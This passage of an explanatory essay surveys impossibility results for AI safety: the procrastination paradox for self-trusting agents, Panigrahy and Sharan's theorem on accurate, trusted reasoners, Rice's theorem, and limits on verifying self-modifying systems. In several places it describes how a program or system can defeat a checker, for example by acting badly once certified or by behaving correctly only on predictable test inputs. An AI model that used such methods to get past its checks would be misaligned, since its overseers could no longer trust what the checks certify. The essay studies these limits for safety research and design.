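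The loss matters when an agent must decide whether to rely on its successors. Fallenstein and Soares report that the probabilistic system is subject to the procrastination paradox "in almost the same form as proof-based systems". They cite Fallenstein's 2014 technical report, *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*. The derivation below follows directly from the reflection principle and is not taken from that report.

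Number the agents 1, 2, 3 and so on, one for each step. They all use the same probabilities P. Let L<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button", and let agent n press the button exactly when P(L<sub>n</sub>) is less than 1. (A self-referential definition like the one for G makes this possible.)

1. Suppose that P(L<sub>n</sub>) is less than 1 for some n.
2. If some agent after n + 1 presses, then some agent after n does. So P(L<sub>n+1</sub>) is at most P(L<sub>n</sub>), and is also less than 1.
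3. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain that P(L<sub>n+1</sub>) is less than 1.
4. It is therefore certain that agent n + 1 presses the button, since that is the rule agent n + 1 follows.
5. But then it is certain of L<sub>n</sub>, so P(L<sub>n</sub>) = 1, which contradicts step 1.

So P(L<sub>n</sub>) = 1 for every n, and no agent ever presses the button. Each one waits because it is certain that a later agent will act.

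Lowering the required confidence doesn't help. Suppose each agent presses unless the probability that a later one will press is at least 99%. The same five steps, with 0.99 in place of 1 in the inequalities, show that this probability is always at least 99%, so again nobody presses. If it is always above 99%, the reasoner knows this too. It is then certain, for each numbered agent, that this agent will not press, yet more than 99% confident that one of them will. Coherence allows this because its rules only combine finitely many sentences, and the reasoner can imagine a press at a step beyond all the ordinary numbers.

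### Believing one's own reflection principle

A reasoner can satisfy the reflection principle without believing that it does. But an agent that wants to rely on a successor with the same design would also need to believe that the principle holds for reasoners like itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent reasoner that satisfies the principle must assign probability 0 to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies the principle.

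One way to prove this is to suppose that P(R) is positive and let H be the sentence "P(H and R) is less than P(R)".

1. Suppose R and H are both true. There is a fraction between P(H and R) and P(R), so the reflection principle makes the reasoner certain that the first is less than the second. That is H. But if the reasoner is certain of H, P(H and R) must equal P(R), which contradicts H. So R implies that H is false.
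2. Since this follows from its axioms, the reasoner gives "H and R" a probability of 0, which is less than P(R).
3. The reasoner really does satisfy the reflection principle, so it is certain that P(H and R) is less than P(R). It is therefore certain of H, and P(H and R) equals P(R). This is positive, which contradicts step 2.

The post adds, without proof, that weaker combinations are possible. One coherent reasoner satisfies the principle and is certain of its own coherence. Another is certain of both its coherence and the principle, but doesn't satisfy the principle. The result rules out an approach the researchers had hoped would work, in which a reasoner starts with a small positive probability for its own principle and gains strength by repeatedly conditioning on it.

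A commenter on the post asks whether a principle with a small margin of error would be enough. Someone replies that one such principle follows from the original for each sentence separately, but an agent would want the reasoner to be certain of a single statement that covers all sentences at once. The person replying thinks Christiano had a proof that this is impossible for small enough margins, but doesn't remember the details. A later comment includes a sketch of a possible proof and a suggestion that someone check it.

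### Repairs and objections

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the paradox also arises with reflective oracles, which researchers derived from the probabilistic system. Readers of the post questioned whether the paradox matters. One noted that the argument for waiting resembles a proof by induction without a first case. With finitely many agents, the last one has no successor to rely on, so it presses the button. If there are a trillion agents, all but the last still wait, but this is harmless if it doesn't matter when the button is pressed. Another reader thought it unreasonable to expect correct answers to infinite problems, since so many methods of reasoning fail on them.

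One reply in the same discussion is that people immediately see that waiting forever is a mistake, even in the infinite case. The formal system doesn't capture how they see this, which is a reason for caution about its other conclusions. This seems to be a fair criticism of the system as a model of good reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that real AI systems will procrastinate, because a deadline prevents this particular failure.

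Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to utility functions in which sufficiently late actions make little difference. If a press at the next step is worth only 0.9 times as much as a press now, then waiting is worth at most 0.9 and pressing is worth 1, so the agent presses immediately, whatever it believes about its successors. Fallenstein expects this restriction to allow a general proof that agents act optimally, but the post doesn't give one. The restriction also changes what the agent values. A participant in the discussion asked whether a wonderful civilization that eventually dies could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts forever, and an agent with such a utility function has to answer yes.

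Fallenstein and Soares describe a repair in which the agent still relies on proofs but trusts its successors only about certain claims. It uses an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is sound for claims of the form "for every step t, this checkable condition holds". An example is the claim that, for every t, the AI has not destroyed the world by step t. The claim that someone will press the button at some step doesn't have this form, so the argument for procrastination fails. An agent can use these theories to justify rewriting itself any number of times.

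With discounting, the claim that an action is at least as good as the fallback can take the required form. It becomes the claim that, for every pair of cutoffs, the new action's reward by the first cutoff plus the most it could still earn is at least the fallback's reward by the second. If the new action were worse, some finite pair of cutoffs would show it. With this repair, the wanted conclusion about rewrites can be proved again, but for a narrower kind of trust.

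Later work has relaxed other parts of the problem. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to questions whose answers are fixed but haven't been calculated, such as the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π. It revises these probabilities as it computes, so its knowledge of the answers can improve over time. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes, considers an agent that makes errors about which action will be best in the future. An error of up to ε adds at most ε to the final result, so the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. According to the notes, this stability bound doesn't guarantee tiling. Tiling requires that the error shrink to 0 as the agent learns and that the bound hold for every observation a self-modification might lead to.

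The obstacle also disappears if an agent no longer has to approve changes to its whole design. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski's 2024 call for work on tiling agents, suggested keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and letting only the system beneath it become more powerful. The reader thought this might make it easier to prove that the AI will have desirable properties, but acknowledged that a system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence may still need to overcome the obstacle.

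### Proving the conclusions again

Any agent that met the original definition also meets a relaxed one, so a proof that such an agent exists still holds. But a theorem about *every* agent that meets the definition may no longer hold, because it must now cover more agents and its proof may depend on the weakened condition.

Each conclusion that made the original definition attractive therefore needs a new proof under the relaxed one. The fixed-point theorem proves that Christiano and colleagues' reasoner exists, and the reflection principle lets it know its own probabilities to within any margin. Neither guarantees that the reasoner can safely leave a task to its successors, and the button problem is a case where it can't.

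## Judging theorems that say no safe agent exists

Some researchers set out to prove that no agent in a class can meet a given definition. Such a theorem makes a claim about every agent in the class, so it is not vacuous. Whether it matters depends on which of the definition's conditions the proof relies on, whether anyone needs them to be that strong, and whether an agent could meet a weaker version. If a slightly weaker definition is satisfiable and would serve the same purpose, the theorem rules out very little that anyone wanted.

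### A program that consults its own verifier

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no AI system has three particular properties at once. A system here takes a problem and either answers it or outputs "don't know", and it may make random choices. An earlier version, titled "Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence", used different names for two of the properties.

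- *Accuracy* (earlier "safety"): every answer that the system has any chance of giving is correct.
- *Trust*: everyone in some group of people assumes that the system is accurate.
- *Human-level reasoning* (earlier "artificial general intelligence"): whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has a non-zero probability of solving it too.

The theorem is that a system that is accurate and trusted by some group is not a human-level reasoner. One of the tasks it covers is to classify programs as well-behaved, meaning that they halt on every input, or not well-behaved. Suppose that system A is deterministic and always produces an output. We can write a program G that has access to its own code and does the following:

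1. Run A on G.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, halt.

If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops, and if A outputs "not well-behaved", G halts, so A is wrong either way. An accurate A must therefore output "don't know", and then G halts. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can conclude from this that G is well-behaved, but A can't output that answer without being wrong.

A longer version covers systems that make random choices or sometimes run forever. Instead of running A, G takes as input a program P and a supposed record T of A's work on P. If T is a valid record that ends in "well-behaved", G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise G halts immediately. Suppose A could output "well-behaved" for G itself, with record T. On the input (G, T), G would have to return something different from its own output, so it never returns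 anything and A was wrong. An accurate A therefore can never call G well-behaved. Panigrahy and Sharan state this lemma for every A, but a system that calls every program well-behaved will call G well-behaved too. The theorem is unaffected because it already assumes accuracy.

We can't dismiss the result by pointing out that real computers are finite. For any time limit, Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that runs A to find out whether the program itself will still be running at the limit. If A answers yes, the program halts at once. Otherwise it loops. An accurate A can't answer yes until the limit has almost passed. Someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't halt in time, even if the limit is a trillion steps.

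### What each condition contributes

Any two of the three properties are compatible, so the three together form a minimal core. The following examples for program verification are not from the paper.

- A system that always outputs "don't know" is accurate, and people can trust it.
- A system that tosses a coin between "well-behaved" and "not well-behaved" has a 50% chance of solving each problem. It is therefore a human-level reasoner by the definition, and someone might trust it by mistake.
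- A third system picks a whole number n at random, with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, and checks every proof of up to n characters in standard set theory. It outputs a verdict if it finds a proof of one and "don't know" otherwise. If set theory proves only truths about programs, this system is accurate. It has some chance of finding any solution that people can prove in set theory, so it is a human-level reasoner if their proofs use nothing stronger.

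People restricted to set theory can't prove that the third system is accurate, since set theory can't prove its own consistency. Those who trust the system have therefore added an assumption that the system itself doesn't use, and this assumption lets them solve the problem about G. The Löbian obstacle has the same source.

We could build a new system that solves the old system's G by assuming the old system is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan reply, correctly, that the new system has a G of its own. But people can solve that G only if they also trust the new system, which is a further assumption.

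The definition of human-level reasoning would also exclude many humans. If a program could reproduce all of a person's answers, we could write a version of G for that person. The person couldn't solve it, but colleagues who trusted the person's accuracy could. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they distinguish their theorem from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that no machine can match the human mind.

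### Weakening the conditions

Accuracy allows the system to abstain, but human-level reasoning forbids abstaining on any problem that a human can provably solve. Suppose we weaken the second requirement, so that the system must solve a problem only when people can prove a solution in set theory without assuming that the system is accurate. The proof-searching system then has all three properties, provided that set theory proves only truths about programs and that somebody assumes so. This system is useless in practice because it has only a 1 in 2<sup>999</sup> chance of searching as far as proofs of 1,000 characters. But it shows that the theorem depends on letting people use the assumption that the system is accurate, which the system itself can't use.

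Panigrahy and Sharan themselves consider a system that is allowed some errors. They call a system *calibrated* if, whenever it outputs "halts" with some probability p above 0, the program really halts with a probability within 0.25 of p, and similarly for "does not halt". They then describe a program that runs the system on itself many times to estimate whether p is above ½. It loops if the estimate is above ½ and halts if it is below. Unless p is 0, the program's chance of halting is too far from p, so a calibrated system that always produces an output never outputs "halts". The program then halts with a probability of at least 99%. (The paper concludes that the system always abstains, but its definition would also let the system output "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.)

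This kind of calibration tolerates errors but still has to hold for every program. In practice, we might accept a system that is wrong about one in a thousand of the programs people submit. Allowing errors doesn't help a deterministic system with its own G, because its answer will be either wrong or "don't know". A person can run the system, see its output and work out what G does, so the system still falls short if it has to match people on every problem.

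The obstacle disappears if we compare the system with people only on average. If people solve 6,000 of 10,000 problems and the system solves 9,500, the system still does better than people even if G is among the 500 it misses. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also say that the theorem doesn't rule out meeting all three goals under relaxed definitions "that could still be useful in many practical applications".

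Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, measured how often a related obstacle arises when checking whether ordinary programs ever perform a forbidden operation. Among 483,641 very short programs, methods that never guess certified 98.2% for safety and made no errors. In a separate sample of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, running each for 8 steps missed 30.2%, but running each for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from programs designed to defeat the checker and is rare otherwise, though random instructions are a poor model of what an AI system would write.

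An average is the wrong standard when somebody is trying to defeat the checker, because an attacker who can run it will look for programs it gets wrong and submit those. A gatekeeper can block such programs by rejecting everything it can't prove safe. But it then rejects some safe programs too, and has to give up matching humans on every problem.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalized the undecidability of the halting problem to almost every question about what programs do. **Rice's theorem** concerns properties that depend only on a program's input-output behaviour, including whether it gives any output. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

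To prove this, suppose that a program that never gives any output lacks the property, and choose some program Q that has it. (If the silent program has the property, choose a Q that lacks it.) For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w and, if M stops, behaves like Q. If M never stops, the new program never gives any output. Deciding whether the new program has the property would therefore tell us whether M stops on w, which would solve the halting problem.

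It is easy to read too much into this. Compare two claims:

- For every checker, there is a program that it fails to judge correctly.
- There is a program that every checker fails to judge correctly.

Rice's theorem implies that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. But for any given program, some checker is right, because either the one that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is correct. Finding out which requires a proof about that program, which is often easy. For example, a program that ignores its input and outputs 0 will never output 1.

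Pérez-Acle gives a good example of the first claim. For any checker that approves only safe programs, we can write a program that searches for the checker's certificate that the program itself is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The checker can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. We have proved it safe by relying on the checker's soundness, as people rely on A's accuracy in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem.

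Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that, because of Rice's theorem, designers should build systems from components already proved to be aligned rather than try to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. In one of their designs, a judge function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output that it accepts. This works for any model that always halts, if we can write a good judge function, which they admit is the main difficulty. If the judge rejects nearly everything, the system nearly always gives the default output and is close to a trivial witness.

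Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if there are only finitely many possible inputs, since we could in principle check them all, but halting alone isn't enough. For example, a program could take an input n, simulate some machine for n steps, and give a harmful output if the machine has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe exactly when the machine never stops, so a method for deciding whether every such program is safe would also solve the halting problem.

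### Certifying a system that changes itself

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no verifier of general systems, meaning those that can carry out any computation and modify themselves without restriction, can be sound (approving only safe systems), complete (approving every safe system) and fast. Dropping soundness or completeness removes the conflict, but a verifier can then meet the other two requirements by approving every system (if soundness is dropped) or none (if completeness is dropped).

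In reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that we can check any one finite system exhaustively, but argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a single method that works for all statements. A particular safety property may still have a proof that covers every finite configuration, and a designer may only need a proof that covers the hardware in use.

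The paper's main new theorem applies Rice's theorem to updates. For certain update rules, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next update will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita shows that the theorem isn't vacuous with an example in which "safe" means that a program halts on every input, and the update makes the program run forever on every input except 0.

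The paper then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system *known to be safe* will stay safe after the update. Its own example refutes this, because the update makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about every system known to be safe. The theorem covers all programs, and the undecidability may come entirely from the programs whose present safety is unknown.

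Gumbau Mezquita also infers that we can certify a system's lasting safety only once its behaviour has stopped changing, so only narrow AI can be certified in this way. This doesn't follow either. Call a system safe if it answers every input with an even number. Let each update add 2 to every answer, except that an answer of 0 becomes 1. A system that always answers 2 will then always answer 4, then 6, then 8 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but we can easily prove that every version is safe. The update rule meets the theorem's conditions, since a system that always answers 0 becomes unsafe and one that never answers stays unsafe. No algorithm can judge every starting system under this rule, but we can still certify that the system that starts by always answering 2 will stay safe forever.

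The paper also claims that weaker, bounded verification fails. At each stage, a verifier observes a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and approves the system if all the observed behaviour is correct. Someone who knows the rule can construct a sequence of systems that behave correctly on the observed inputs and badly on all others. The verifier approves them all, although none is safe.

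This is a reasonable warning about test suites that a system's developers can predict. But the definition of a bounded scheme excludes verifiers that read the system's code or check a proof about it, and a proof can cover infinitely many inputs in a few lines. The definition also excludes tests chosen at random after the system is fixed. If a system fails on 1% of inputs, 500 random tests have a 99.3% chance of finding a failure. If it fails on one input in a million, the chance is only about 0.05%, so random testing is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes.

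Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI to supervise another only moves the problem to the supervisor, which would also have to be a general, self-modifying system to be adequate. But a simple, fixed proof checker can oversee a far more capable system that must supply a proof before acting. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and objects that the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This limitation reduces completeness, not safety. The paper also states that its theorems don't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

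### Using impossibility results in design

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of such theorems and conjectures and sort them by mechanism:

- *deduction*: limits on what we can prove or compute;
- *indistinguishability*: different causes that produce the same data;
- *induction*: finite experience that fits many models;
- *tradeoffs*: goals that we can't fully achieve together;
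- *intractability*: problems that need too much time or memory.

The survey lists Rice's theorem under deduction, and the main theorems of Panigrahy and Sharan and of Gumbau Mezquita belong there too. Panigrahy and Sharan's time-limited version is closer to intractability. Gumbau Mezquita's result about bounded schemes resembles indistinguishability, because safe and unsafe systems produce the same observations. Audere's shutdown proof falls under tradeoffs.

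Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems are too specific, or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. One is that humanity can't stay safely in control of a superior intelligence. Its proof concerns only *explicit control*, in which an agent takes every command literally, and relies on self-referential commands. They point out that the same proof would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. An argument with that consequence gives little reason for special concern about AI. Another result, that some AI decisions are impossible to explain, assumes that only a proof counts as an explanation.

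The survey concludes that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of safety, but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out every 100% guarantee, since we can prove many individual programs safe. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue more convincingly that we don't know the axioms of the physical world, so a proof about a program may rest on a wrong model of its surroundings. Probabilistic guarantees also rest on assumptions. For example, the 99.3% figure for random tests is informative only if the system will face inputs like those in the tests.

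Even so, the deductive theorems are useful. They show that no company, however much it spends, can build software that approves every safe program, rejects every unsafe one and always reaches a verdict. Researchers who know this can stop looking for such a checker and decide which requirement to give up. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) cites the type systems of programming languages as a precedent. These systems restrict how people may write programs so that a compiler can guarantee certain properties before a program runs.

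Pérez-Acle makes similar comparisons for several mechanisms already in use:

| Mechanism | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe | some safe programs |
| Ethereum's gas limit | caps the computation in each transaction | unlimited running time |
| runtime monitor | blocks a forbidden operation when a program attempts it | a verdict before the program runs |
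| proof-carrying code | requires each program to come with a proof that a machine can check | safe programs without a proof |

A time limit makes safety decidable, because a checker can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take almost that long on some programs, so a faster checker must sometimes abstain or make a mistake. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

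Pérez-Acle also shows how to relax completeness without losing what the designer needs. The gatekeeper must approve the programs it is obliged to admit, but not every safe program. A gatekeeper can meet this requirement, reject every forbidden program and always reach a verdict exactly when some decidable set contains all the obligatory programs and no forbidden ones. For instance, if the obligatory programs all load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognize them by their form.

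The wording of a requirement also affects whether it can be verified. A finite record of a program's behaviour can confirm that the program published a signed statement before acting, but not that it will never perform a forbidden operation, because the next step might be the first violation. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing requirements that a finite record can confirm, where possible. Such a requirement may protect less, though, since a program can publish a signed statement and then do harm.
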